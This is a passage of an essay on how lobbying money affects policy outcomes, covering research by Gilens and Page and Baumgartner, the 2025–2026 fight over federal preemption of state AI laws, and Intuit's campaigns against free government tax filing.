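The best-known evidence for the power of wealth is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans on middle incomes and among those at the 90th income percentile, and compared the number of powerful interest groups for and against. Then they checked whether the change happened within four years. Bashir (2015) reprints their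 main coefficients, which measure how strongly each factor was associated with policy change.

| Factor | On its own | With the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Support among average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support among the affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Balance of interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens and mass-membership groups have little or none.

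Bashir's main objection is that average citizens and the affluent wanted nearly the same things. The correlation between their views was 0.94 before Gilens and Page corrected for survey error and 0.78 afterwards, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. Bashir ran the same kind of regression on simulated data in which average citizens did have influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4. The estimate still came out near zero in more than 20% of trials. In the real data, when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent. The affluent also weren't especially rich, with household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars.

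The figure for interest groups matters more to advocates facing an industry, and Bashir's simulation doesn't overturn it. A proposal was more likely to succeed if more powerful groups supported it than opposed it. But this measure counts groups rather than dollars, and groups may prefer to join campaigns that already look likely to win. The whole model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page's results are closer to those of Baumgartner's team than the headlines suggest, because both leave over 90% of the variation to other causes.

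The two studies can also both be right. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that a few interests at the top can regularly get their way while the total resources on opposing sides cancel out. Past success also gives those top interests a reason to hire more lobbyists and defend what they have.

### Small changes in the odds, large returns

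Companies keep spending money on lobbying despite its small effect on outcomes, partly because some goals are much easier to achieve with money than others. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), the best evidence that spending works comes from direct benefits to specific interests, such as tax loopholes and earmarks (spending that Congress directs to a particular project).

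Brian Richter and co-authors reported in 2009 that American companies that spent more on lobbying paid lower effective tax rates the following year. Raquel Alexander and co-authors studied a 2004 law that let multinationals bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate, and found that the companies that had lobbied for it saved many times what they had spent on lobbying. Both results probably overstate what lobbying achieved, because a company that lobbies hard on tax may also employ better tax accountants, and companies that hadn't lobbied for the 2004 tax break could use it too.

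Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy bills in Congress dealt with the puzzle more directly. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing very little but that it still earned companies a good return on average. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a tax clause is worth $400 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 5% to 6%. Then

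expected profit = (0.06 − 0.05) × $400 million − $1 million = $3 million

The company makes an average of three dollars for every dollar it spends, even though the clause still has a 94% chance of failing. Raising the clause's chance of passing by a quarter of a percentage point would cover the cost.

Researchers would almost certainly miss an effect of this size. In 100 such campaigns, they would expect six successes with the lobbying and five without it. To detect that difference reliably, they would need roughly 8,000 campaigns of each kind. A study of 98 issues can therefore find no clear link between money and success even if every company in it spends its money wisely.

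A public-interest group can also do a lot of good by slightly improving the odds, but it receives none of the money saved. A company can pay for next year's lobbying out of this year's tax savings, while the advocates have to ask their donors for more money.

Narrow benefits also tend to have no organised opponents, because their costs are spread across many people, but in the 98 issues most sides faced an opponent with similar resources. This difference is probably the main reason studies of private benefits find that lobbying pays, while studies of contested policies find that the richer side wins only about half the time.

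### Money and access

Money may also buy the attention of powerful people. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked congressional offices to meet some of its members, who had all donated to campaigns. It told some offices that the visitors were donors and others only that they were local constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were considerably more likely to attend when told they would meet donors. Because the organisation assigned the wording at random, the difference must be due to the mention of donations. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

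Access to legislators is useful to lobbyists even when they change no one's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully chosen legislators. A senator who already favours a testing rule for AI models still needs a draft text, expert witnesses and a count of likely votes. A group that supplies these helps the senator do more for the rule. Studies of whether contributions switch votes will miss this kind of influence.

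Money can also weaken a legislator's efforts without changing their vote, an effect that voting records don't show. One lobbyist told Leech and colleagues about a close ally in Congress who voted as the lobbyist had hoped but would not press other members to do the same. The lobbyist said this was because the ally wanted to raise money from business, especially the high-tech industry.

Across the 98 issues, the average business had 0.72 party leaders and White House officials actively supporting its position, compared with 0.33 for the average citizen group. Citizen groups had more allies among ordinary members of Congress and lower-ranking agency officials, 3.20 to 2.37. Only the number of allies in the middle tier, made up of committee leaders and senior agency officials, had a statistically significant correlation with a side's success. That correlation was weak, at 0.17, and businesses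 had only slightly more of these allies than citizen groups, 2.66 to 2.30.

### What the studies imply for a small group

A group's own budget is a poor predictor of whether it will win, but the balance between whole sides probably matters. The literature review *Informational Lobbying* assigns 80% confidence to the view that well-resourced groups are no more or less likely to succeed in general, and 60% to the view that the difference in numbers or spending between the two sides influences the outcome. A small group may therefore gain more by winning over a richer organisation or a committee chair than by doubling its own budget.

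There is much less evidence that small groups can beat a united industry by themselves. The poorer groups that won in Washington often had rich allies, and the citizen groups in the EU usually had the Commission on their side. Few cases in these studies resemble an AI safety group opposing the frontier developers without the support of another industry or a senior official. The seven issues with much richer defenders are the closest comparison, but seven is too few for a reliable success rate.

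Advocates should probably worry most about narrow benefits that nobody else opposes. In AI policy, these might be a tax credit for data centres or an exemption for one type of developer, added to a much larger bill. A group that follows only the main safety bills could miss them.

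## Blocking a rule is easier than passing one

Opponents of change won on most of the 98 Washington issues that Baumgartner's team followed. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) reported no change on 68 of them after two years, and most were still unchanged after four. A side that defends current policy has a status quo advantage, meaning that it is more likely to win than an equally strong side that wants to replace the policy.

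In AI policy, the advantage of defending the status quo usually goes to the industry, because few binding rules exist and most developers want to keep it that way. But since 2025, AI companies and investors have sought a federal override of state AI laws, which puts public-interest advocates in the stronger position of defending existing law.

### Why current policy usually survives

A federal bill needs a sponsor and then a committee chair willing to take it up, and most bills fail at this stage. *Informational Lobbying* lists the obstacles that follow. The committee can rewrite the bill or vote it down, and party leaders can refuse to schedule a vote. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers then have to approve identical text, which the president can veto. *Informational Lobbying* found that 99% of the several thousand House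 bills named in lobbyists' 2018 reports never came to a floor vote.

Suppose a bill has to clear seven such stages and has a 70% chance at each. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.7^7, or about 8%. Supporters who guarantee its passage at one stage raise that only to about 12%, while opponents who block it at one stage reduce it to zero. Real stages aren't independent, since a bill that party leaders want will get through most of them easily, but opponents still need to stop it only once.

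Congress also has little time, so a proposal can fail even when no one opposes it. The repeal of the telephone tax stalled for years because leaders had more urgent things to schedule.

Uncertainty about consequences also helps those trying to block a rule. Supporters have to persuade legislators that it will work, while opponents only have to raise doubts. Kimball and Leech (2006) found that defenders of the status quo on the 98 issues did far less lobbying than challengers, and mostly attacked the proposed alternatives, saying little about the merits of current policy. A developer fighting a testing rule can do the same by asking which tests would catch a dangerous model and how long they would delay a safe one, questions nobody can answer with confidence before the rule exists.

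Baumgartner adds a more abstract reason. If policy reflects the balance of power plus some chance, then

change in policy = change in power + chance

Power shifts slowly, so we should expect policy to change rarely over a few years, and when it does change, we shouldn't expect the richer side to win predictably. This argument fits AI less well than banking or farming, because much of the status quo in AI is the absence of a rule, not a settlement that rival groups reached after decades of bargaining, and because the industry's wealth has grown very quickly.

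### How big the advantage is

The best-known estimate, credited to the political scientist Amy McKay, is that it takes about 3.5 lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it.

The ratio is sensitive to error because it divides one uncertain estimate by another. If each opponent lowered a proposal's odds by 3.5% and each supporter raised them by 1%, the ratio would be 3.5, but it would be 7 if the supporter's true effect were 0.5%, and 1.75 if it were 2%. McKay and Webb (2018), in *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity*, reanalyzed the 77 issues in McKay's survey of lobbyists, which date from around 1980. Proposals with more opponents were less likely to pass and those with more supporters were more likely to, but neither relationship was statistically significant after they controlled for the president's position. The direction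 of McKay's ratio is believable, but the exact figure is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

Other studies support this. *Informational Lobbying* puts 70% confidence on the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it. It relies partly on a study of 1,400 bills to suspend tariffs, in which opponents' spending had the larger effect. It also cites estimates of lobbying on Supreme Court nominations, but one is hard to believe. It implies that a quarter less lobbying against Clarence Thomas would have won him 33 more votes, turning a 52–48 confirmation into 85–15. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports on the climate bill that passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

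Business faces the same obstacles when it wants something new. *Businesses don't always get what they want* (2015) reports that, on the 98 issues, companies facing organised opposition succeeded only about a quarter of the time over the shorter of two periods.

Small groups can't use this advantage equally well everywhere. Hojnacki et al. (2012) cite research showing that in ballot initiatives, where voters decide directly, citizen groups are relatively good at passing measures but worse than economic interests at blocking them. Money probably explains the difference. Defeating an initiative requires advertising to a whole state, whereas a bill in Congress can fail because one committee chair is unconvinced.

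### The moratorium of 2025

American states may regulate AI unless federal law overrides, or preempts, their rules. House Republicans tried to change that status quo in May 2025 by putting a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and budget bill. Over the following 19 months, the industry and its allies repeatedly sought some form of preemption.

| When | Vehicle | What it would do | Result |
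|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, later five | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Annual defence bill | Override state AI laws | Leaders left it out |
| Dec 2025 | Executive order | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some federal money | Took effect |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a national standard | No legal force |
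| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Override state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it |
| Autumn 2026 | FRONTIER Act and a reported Senate bill | Set federal AI rules, with preemption in the FRONTIER Act | Neither had become law by early December |

Putting the ban in a budget bill took away much of the defenders' advantage. Congress was using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, so opponents couldn't block the bill with 41 votes. Republicans were also determined to pass the rest of the bill, so a member who disliked the ban had to vote against the party's tax cuts or find a majority to remove the ban. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there.

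Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban, but their lobbying reports don't show what they spent on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the unions opposed it, and their spending on this fight is also unclear. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and so did 17 Republican governors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it publicly.

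Reconciliation rules bar provisions that have little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He still needed votes from his own party, and on 29 June he reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The ban would last five years and exempt some laws on child safety and personal likeness. Child-safety groups and conservative activists attacked the exemptions as too weak. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and offered an amendment to remove the ban, with support from the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The Senate approved the amendment early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

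The 99 to 1 vote makes the outcome look more certain than it was. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. After Blackburn abandoned the compromise, Republican senators had little reason to vote to keep a provision that was about to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. A day earlier, with the compromise still in place, the vote might have been close.

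### The defence bill and the executive order

In November House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. This time Trump campaigned for it openly. The industry had also built an election operation since the summer. Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was part of a push funded with more than $100 million. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national standard. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traced many of the people involved to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, and found them reusing methods from the cryptocurrency industry's campaigns. Safety advocates had started their own super PACs, with less money.

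State attorneys general and legislators wrote to Congress again, and advocacy groups lobbied against the plan. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that preemption would not go into the defence bill and that leaders would look for another way to pass it.

The procedure favoured preemption's opponents. In July they needed only a majority to remove the ban from a bill. In December, supporters had to add it to one, using text that both chambers would accept and that could win 60 votes in the Senate. Some Republicans objected to overriding the states, Democrats had no reason to supply the missing votes, and a large advertising budget did not change the count in a few weeks.

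Nine days later Trump signed an executive order, which needed no votes. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Advocates lost, with no committee chair or reluctant senator to appeal to.

Their loss was limited, though. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't cancel a state law. Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has made that argument against every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes how Colorado's law became the test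 case in court. The order may still discourage states from passing new laws, because a legislator who expects a federal lawsuit and a cut in broadband funds has a reason to write a weaker bill or wait.

Trump had also asked his advisers to draft legislation. In March 2026 the White House published the resulting framework, which urged Congress to override state laws that burden AI development but to leave some matters, such as protecting children, to the states. The framework only made recommendations, so the decision on preemption went back to Congress.

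### The federal bills of 2026

By June supporters were offering something in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would suspend only state laws on AI development, for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

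Industry had conceded a lot since its first demand, which was ten years of preemption with no federal safety rule in exchange. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

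By October Obernolte and Trahan had a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that wrote the 2025 moratorium, endorsed part of it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because it included preemption. Party leaders also objected that Trahan had bypassed them. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating a second bill but appeared far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would pass one of these bills in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

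Democrats began writing alternatives. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a bill that would create a federal agency to set standards and an emergency switch to let the government shut down models. Cantwell published a framework for constant oversight of frontier models by government and independent experts, but left out preemption of state rules. Trahan introduced a separate bill on liability. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation of technology, replied that no compromise was possible unless Cantwell seriously pursued preemption for frontier models. Each party could therefore block what the other wanted most, and Hashim and Irwin expected none of the bills to pass in 2026.

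By early December Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws, which by then included California's and New York's rules for frontier developers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the Democrats' November victory but thinks a federal standard has become possible. That standard would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

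There is no public total for what either side spent on the 2026 bills.

### Did advocates win, or did officials?

Advocates' budgets seem to have mattered very little here. A senator ended the moratorium, and party leaders in the House kept preemption out of the defence bill. State officials had their own reason to oppose preemption, which would take away their power to make and enforce AI laws. The 40 attorneys general probably didn't need a nonprofit to alert them, since they wrote their letter within days of the House proposal.

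Research on lobbying supports this reading. In Baumgartner's data, the side with more high-level government allies won on 78% of the 23 issues where the number of allies differed, while the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. McKay and Webb estimated that a proposal had a 50% chance of adoption if the president said nothing, 81% if he supported it and 18% if he opposed it.

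But by November 2025, President Trump wanted preemption. On the 98 issues, defenders of the status quo usually lost when the White House wanted a change. Opponents of preemption have kept Congress from passing it for 19 months, and Trump campaigned against their position for part of that time. Both sides had official support, so that alone can't explain the opponents' success.

Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) found that policymakers become active supporters of a cause in response to the overall structure of a conflict, not the resources of individual lobbying groups. A side that includes Republican governors, parents' groups and unions gives a wavering senator more political cover than any one of them could, though no single group can then claim sole credit for the result.

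The best evidence for advocates' influence is Blackburn's reversal. She abandoned the compromise a day after accepting it, after child-safety groups had attacked its exemptions. But prominent conservatives were pressing her at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing how much the groups mattered. The Senate's need for 60 votes is probably enough to explain the outcome on the defence bill. In 2026 Democratic leaders were annoyed with Trahan for reasons unrelated to advocates. Advocacy groups probably made a real difference in the last days of June 2025 and a smaller one that December, but their effect since then is unknown.

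### What blocking costs

Advocates trying to stop a rule have to block every attempt to pass it. If each of five attempts in Congress had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). Each attempt also uses up advocates' staff time and tests their donors' patience, while a company with a permanent lobbying office can wait for the next large bill and try again.

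A single loss would also shift the advantage to the industry. Once preemption was law, advocates would need to get a repeal through every stage at which they can now stop a bill. A three-year limit softens this, because the preemption would expire unless Congress acted again. But Congress often extends temporary laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in 2015 to last ten years, through fiscal 2035.

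Blocking preemption has also meant going without the rules attached to it. Twice-yearly audits of the four leading developers would have been a large gain for safety groups, if the audits were rigorous, and some of these groups might reasonably have given up the states' laws to get them. Consumer and labour groups would have given up more, since they care about state laws for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Groups that agree on blocking preemption may not agree on what to accept in exchange for it, and as long as they don't, the United States has no general federal law on AI safety.

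## How tax-software companies kept the government out of free filing

For most of the two decades after 1998, Intuit and its allies had the easier task of defending the status quo, in which the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) stayed out of online filing. But officials twice decided to offer people free help with their returns, first in the White House and later in California, and the companies had to get each decision changed. They spent little compared with what the industry stood to lose.

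The evidence on Intuit's methods is unusually good. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained internal company documents, and Joseph Bankman, a Stanford tax professor who opposed Intuit, wrote an account of his own campaign.

### From a White House plan to Free File

In 1998 Congress reorganised the IRS and told it to cooperate with private companies to increase electronic filing. ProPublica's Justin Elliott and Paul Kiel trace that instruction to Intuit's lobbying in *Inside TurboTax's 20-Year Fight to Stop Americans From Filing Their Taxes for Free* (2019). Around 45 million Americans still filled in their returns on paper in 2001. Intuit hoped to sell software to all of them, and a free government website would have competed with it.

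In November 2001, the White House budget office drew up 24 projects to modernise government, including one for the IRS to provide free online filing, according to the government notice *Free Online Electronic Tax Filing Agreement Signed*. Before the office published its 2002 report on the plan, Republican lawmakers led by the congressman from TurboTax's home town wrote to object that the government shouldn't compete with established companies. Intuit's lobbyists also lobbied the White House directly. Members of Congress accused the IRS of secretly planning to undercut the industry, and the agency risked a budget cut if it went ahead.

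The IRS commissioner, Charles Rossotti, had his own reason to oppose the plan. He expected millions of people to ask for help with the software and didn't believe Congress would ever pay for the staff to answer them. The IRS might have delayed the plan even without Intuit, although Intuit was lobbying Congress, which set the agency's budget.

Since 1999, Intuit had given free tax preparation to the poorest filers, partly to show that a government service was unnecessary. It now brought its competitors together as the Free File Alliance and proposed that they offer free preparation on a larger scale instead. Under the October 2002 agreement, the companies together would offer free federal filing to at least 60% of taxpayers, or about 78 million people. In return, the IRS promised not to offer a competing free service, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2002).

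The details favoured the companies. Each had to cover only 10% of taxpayers and could pick them by age, income or state. The companies could charge for state returns and sell loans or "audit defence" to people who came for a free federal return. The IRS had to list the offers only on a special page of its website.

### Why so few people used Free File

In 2004 TaxAct, a small member of the alliance, offered free federal filing to everyone and attracted many new customers. TaxAct's president later testified under oath that Intuit had asked the other members to restrict their offers. Intuit and H&R Block eventually matched TaxAct's offer, and Free File peaked at 5.1 million users in 2005.

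Intuit complained to Congress that the programme had drifted from its purpose of serving the poor. In May 2005 the Justice Department advised that an agreement among the companies to limit their free offers would probably be illegal price fixing, but that the IRS could legally impose the limit itself. The IRS did so that year. One of its officials later explained that paid sales hadn't grown along with free filing, and that the agency had worried about companies going out of business.

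| | 2002 agreement | 2005 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers eligible for some free offer | 60%, about 78 million | 70%, about 93 million |
| Could one company serve everybody free? | Yes | No |
| Income limit | None | $50,000 |

The IRS (2005) announced that the new terms extended free services to 93 million taxpayers. They formally did, but companies could no longer advertise a simple offer open to everyone, and use fell. By 2019, 2.8 million people used the services by ProPublica's count, or 2.5 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *California tried to save the nation from the misery of tax filing*. That was about 3% of those eligible.

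Few people knew the programme existed. The IRS spent around $2 million advertising it in some years and later nothing, while Intuit reported spending $800 million on advertising in 2019. Much of Intuit's marketing promoted TurboTax Free Edition, a commercial product launched in 2007 with a confusingly similar name. People who started a return in Free Edition often learned near the end that they needed a common tax form that only a paid version included. Around the end of 2018, Intuit and H&R Block also added code that hid their Free File pages from search engines.

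Elliott and Kiel estimated that 15 million paying TurboTax customers could have used Free File, and that these customers brought in more than half of the product's revenue. Intuit denied misleading anybody. It told the Los Angeles Times that 17 million people had filed for free with TurboTax in one year, mostly outside the government programme.

The promise not to compete lasted only as long as the contract, so Intuit also wanted protection in law. As a presidential candidate in 2007, Barack Obama had promised simple pre-filled returns. Intuit's allies in Congress responded with bills to make Free File permanent, and an internal company document described a plan to add a spending ban to the IRS's funding bill. Within a few years Congress passed a 3,000-page funding bill with one sentence forbidding the IRS to spend money on giving anyone "a proposed final return".

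Intuit's strategy for 2014–15 also named three business groups, representing women, Latinos and Black Americans, that could support the Free File bills. The company had given money to all three, including $70,000 to the women's group, and all three signed letters to Congress.

The industry also benefited from timing. In 2018 a council of outside experts that advises the IRS prepared a harsh review of Free File. The industry asked for an urgent meeting to renew the contract, which still had two years to run, and the IRS signed new terms two weeks before the review came out. The alliance said it hadn't seen the review and had wanted to settle the renewal before the 2020 election season.

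### California's pre-filled returns

Pre-filled returns go further than free software. The tax agency uses wage data it already receives from employers to fill in a simple return, which the taxpayer can correct, sign or ignore. About 30 countries do this for a large part of their population. The IRS told Congress in 2003 that it couldn't, because employers' wage data didn't reach it in usable form until after the April filing deadline. California had another source in the wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance.

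The Franchise Tax Board, which collects the state's income tax, wanted to use those reports to pre-fill returns for people with the simplest taxes, but it needed approval from its three-member governing board. Bankman (2019) describes what followed in *Mr. Smith Gets an Education*, an unpublished manuscript. Officials were willing to see him because he had helped write a successful state law against tax shelters, and he persuaded two of the three members, a Democrat and a Republican. The day before the board met, the agency received a letter from Intuit's lobbyist, signed by 25 state legislators. The letter called pre-filled returns an invasion of privacy and threatened retaliation if the board went ahead. In August 2004 the board approved a trial, with two votes in favor and one abstention.

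In February 2005 the state posted completed returns to 51,850 people, a programme it named ReadyReturn. The recipients were single, had no dependants and earned only wages from one employer. The California Franchise Tax Board's *ReadyReturn Pilot* (2006) reports the results:

- 11,620 people, or 22% of those invited, filed the return the state had prepared.
- 99% of online users and 98% of paper users said they were satisfied.
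- Fewer than 0.5% of users received an error notice, compared with almost 4% of a control group of similar taxpayers who had not been invited.

The satisfaction figures are probably too high. Only 38% of online users answered the survey, and the response rate in the group that included paper users was 14%. The survey of users also missed people who disliked the pre-filled return and threw it away. In the control group, half thought the government should provide such a service and 38% had no opinion. But whatever the users who ignored the survey thought, about one person in five chose the state's return over their usual method in its first year, even though the state posted it too late for many people who file early.

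### One sentence in a budget bill

The board voted unanimously in 2005 to offer ReadyReturn to nearly a million people the following year. To save postage, and partly to answer the privacy complaint, it would provide the returns online unless taxpayers asked for a paper copy.

Intuit went to the legislature, which was late in passing the state budget. According to Bankman, a key legislator agreed to let the programme expand as long as it cost no more than the trial. Intuit's lobbyist then got the wording changed so that the state also had to run the programme "in the same manner". The state therefore had to print and mail every return, which made a larger programme impossible on the same budget. The governor's office noticed the new wording, but the governor couldn't remove it without vetoing the whole budget.

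Bankman is describing his own defeat, so his account of the negotiations may be one-sided. But the restriction is in the law itself, which the Franchise Tax Board's report reprints. The law also allowed the trial to continue for only one more year unless the legislature passed a new law. Intuit, which had until then needed a law to stop ReadyReturn, now seemed to need only for the legislature not to renew it.

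The sentence might have been easy to stop. Bankman later learned that Intuit's lobbyist often sought favorable provisions in overdue budget bills, and he thought a conversation with friendly legislative staff would have been enough to get someone to check the final text. The tax agency and the controller's office each had an employee who handled relations with the legislature, but nobody was assigned to watch this bill for ReadyReturn.

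### What $30,000 bought

In 2006 Bankman took leave from Stanford to lobby for a bill that would make the programme permanent. After nearly a month he had met only ten of the state's 120 legislators, the ones he had thought most likely to agree. He then hired a lobbying firm for the last four months of the session for $30,000, half its normal price. He had planned to spend the money on a new kitchen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second life for state tax program*. A later account, The Existentialist Republic's *The $93 Million Campaign to Keep Your Taxes Complicated* (2025), puts the fee at $35,000.

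The money bought Bankman access almost at once. On his first day working with the firm, one of its lobbyists took him to the office of a legislator who hadn't returned any of his four calls, and the receptionist found them a time within the hour. The lobbyists also knew which members were undecided, and their presence seemed to reassure legislators that the campaign was serious.

Bankman's lobbying didn't win enough votes. Intuit's lobbyists had often reached legislators first, and at least one legislator had been warned about him by name. Intuit could also offer campaign contributions, and he couldn't. He rewrote the bill in four days to satisfy a conservative Republican who seemed close to supporting it, but the Republican abstained. The bill passed in committee with four votes in favour, none against and three abstentions. In California, abstentions have the same effect as votes against,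 because a bill needs a majority of all members. Newspapers across the state published editorials supporting ReadyReturn, but they persuaded few of the legislators who were leaning against it.

Supporters needed 41 of the 80 votes in the lower house. According to The Existentialist Republic, they were one short on the day they planned to bring the bill to the floor, and the bill died without a vote.

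Bankman came to believe that campaign money explained most of the opposition among Democrats, whose poorer constituents stood to gain. He concedes that some may have objected on principle, and that he couldn't check the stories staff told him about particular members. If the final count really was one vote short, he came close to winning with very little money. The bill also had unpaid support from the state controller's office, the tax agency's staff, several large unions and the state bar association.

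### A million-dollar election and a revival

Intuit next tried to influence the election for controller, the official who chairs the tax board. The Democrat, John Chiang, had voted for ReadyReturn. His Republican opponent, Tony Strickland, hadn't taken a position, but Intuit evidently expected him to oppose it. A company could give a candidate for that office only about $6,000 directly. Intuit therefore put $1 million into an independent committee supporting Strickland, but Chiang won.

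In December 2006 outgoing controller Steve Westly, Chiang and the Republican governor's finance director voted to revive ReadyReturn for a million people. Lawyers for the legislature and the tax board had advised that the board could act on its own authority, and legislative leaders said they wouldn't block it. If the lawyers were right, supporters may never have needed the bill on which Bankman spent a year and $30,000 of his own money.

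The programme still faced attacks every year. In 2009 Republicans in the state Senate held up 20 bills, including some that the lower house had passed unanimously, and made the end of ReadyReturn one of their demands. *Intuit's Nine Lies Kill State E-Filing Programs and Keep 'Free' File Alive* (Ventry, 2010), by a law professor who campaigned for the programme, describes the episode and reports Intuit's spending from the state's disclosure records.

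| Spender and purpose | Amount | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bankman: a lobbying firm for four months of 2006 | $30,000 | Meetings with legislators; the bill passed one committee |
| Intuit: California lobbyists, 2005 to mid-2010 | $1.3m | Blocked expansion in 2005 and the bill in 2006; the programme survived |
| Intuit: the 2006 race for controller | $1m | Its candidate lost |
| Intuit: other California campaign money, 2005–2010 | $1.13m | Contributions to well over 100 politicians |

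Intuit spent more than 100 times as much as Bankman, over a longer period, and still failed to abolish the programme. It had more success in keeping such programmes from spreading. Campaigners in Maryland gave up on a similar scheme when California's stalled. Virginia repealed its own free filing service and adopted the Free File model, which covered far fewer people. The million dollars may also have had some effect despite Strickland's defeat, because officials in other states could see that Intuit might fund their opponents if they supported pre-filled returns.

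The programme also stayed small. About 59,000 of the roughly two million eligible people used it for the 2009 tax year, or 3%, compared with 22% when the state posted finished returns to people's homes. The two groups of taxpayers weren't identical, but the difference is large, and a likely reason is that people now had to find the service themselves. Ventry notes that the tax agency had no money to advertise it because Republicans had blocked the funding.

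ReadyReturn's main idea survives in CalFile, California's free filing website, which can fill in some data for people who register. Since 2015 CalFile has been the only simplified way to file directly with the state. Supporters have kept a government filing service running for two decades, but taxpayers filed only 89,188 CalFile returns for the 2024 tax year, or 0.52% of the total, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *CalFile Online Tax Filing Report* (2026).

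### Did the industry have a case?

Intuit has always said that it opposed these programmes on principle, mainly arguing that an agency that collects, audits and enforces taxes shouldn't also prepare people's returns, because it has an interest in their paying more. National Taxpayers Union's *California's ReadyReturn Program* made a conservative case against the trial, and Government Technology's *Ready. Set. Showdown* reports that other taxpayer groups questioned the dual role. In Washington, Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, gave the same reason for sponsoring bills to protect Free File.

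The California trial gives some evidence that the state did not overstate people's income. If it had, users should have reported less to the IRS than to California, but the average difference changed a user's state tax by less than $3. Users could also correct anything before they signed. But the comparison covers only income, and a return can also overcharge people by leaving out a credit. The Franchise Tax Board seems to have seen that risk, because it rewrote its letter for the second year to remind people to claim credits for rent and childcare. So the objection had some merit even for simple returns, although better instructions could largely address it. It would matter more for a family with several sources of income. Intuit had its own conflict of interest, since it earned more when a worried customer bought an upgrade.

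The argument about cost is weaker. Intuit doubted the state's estimate that ReadyReturn would cost $215,000 a year. By Ventry's figures, from the tax agency, it cost $95,000 to run and saved $125,000 in processing. That is about $1.60 a return before the savings. A federal programme might cost far more per person, as Rossotti warned, because the IRS would have to handle more complicated families and answer their questions. A report that Intuit paid for called the federal costs insurmountable. Independent experts disagree about how hard the change would be.

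Intuit also argued that ReadyReturn duplicated a free service that the industry already provided, but that service, Free File, was a poor substitute. Intuit's own free offer stopped at an income of $31,000, although the programme's limit was $57,000, and in many states its customers had to pay for the state return, which was the return ReadyReturn prepared. Intuit also wrote to California charities that few eligible people used ReadyReturn. This was true, although the company understated the number of users and claimed a 50% fall when the actual fall was 2%. But Free File reached a similarly small share of eligible taxpayers, so both programmes had failed by the industry's own test. Only the returns sent by post in 2005 had attracted many people.

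### The clause that Congress dropped in 2019

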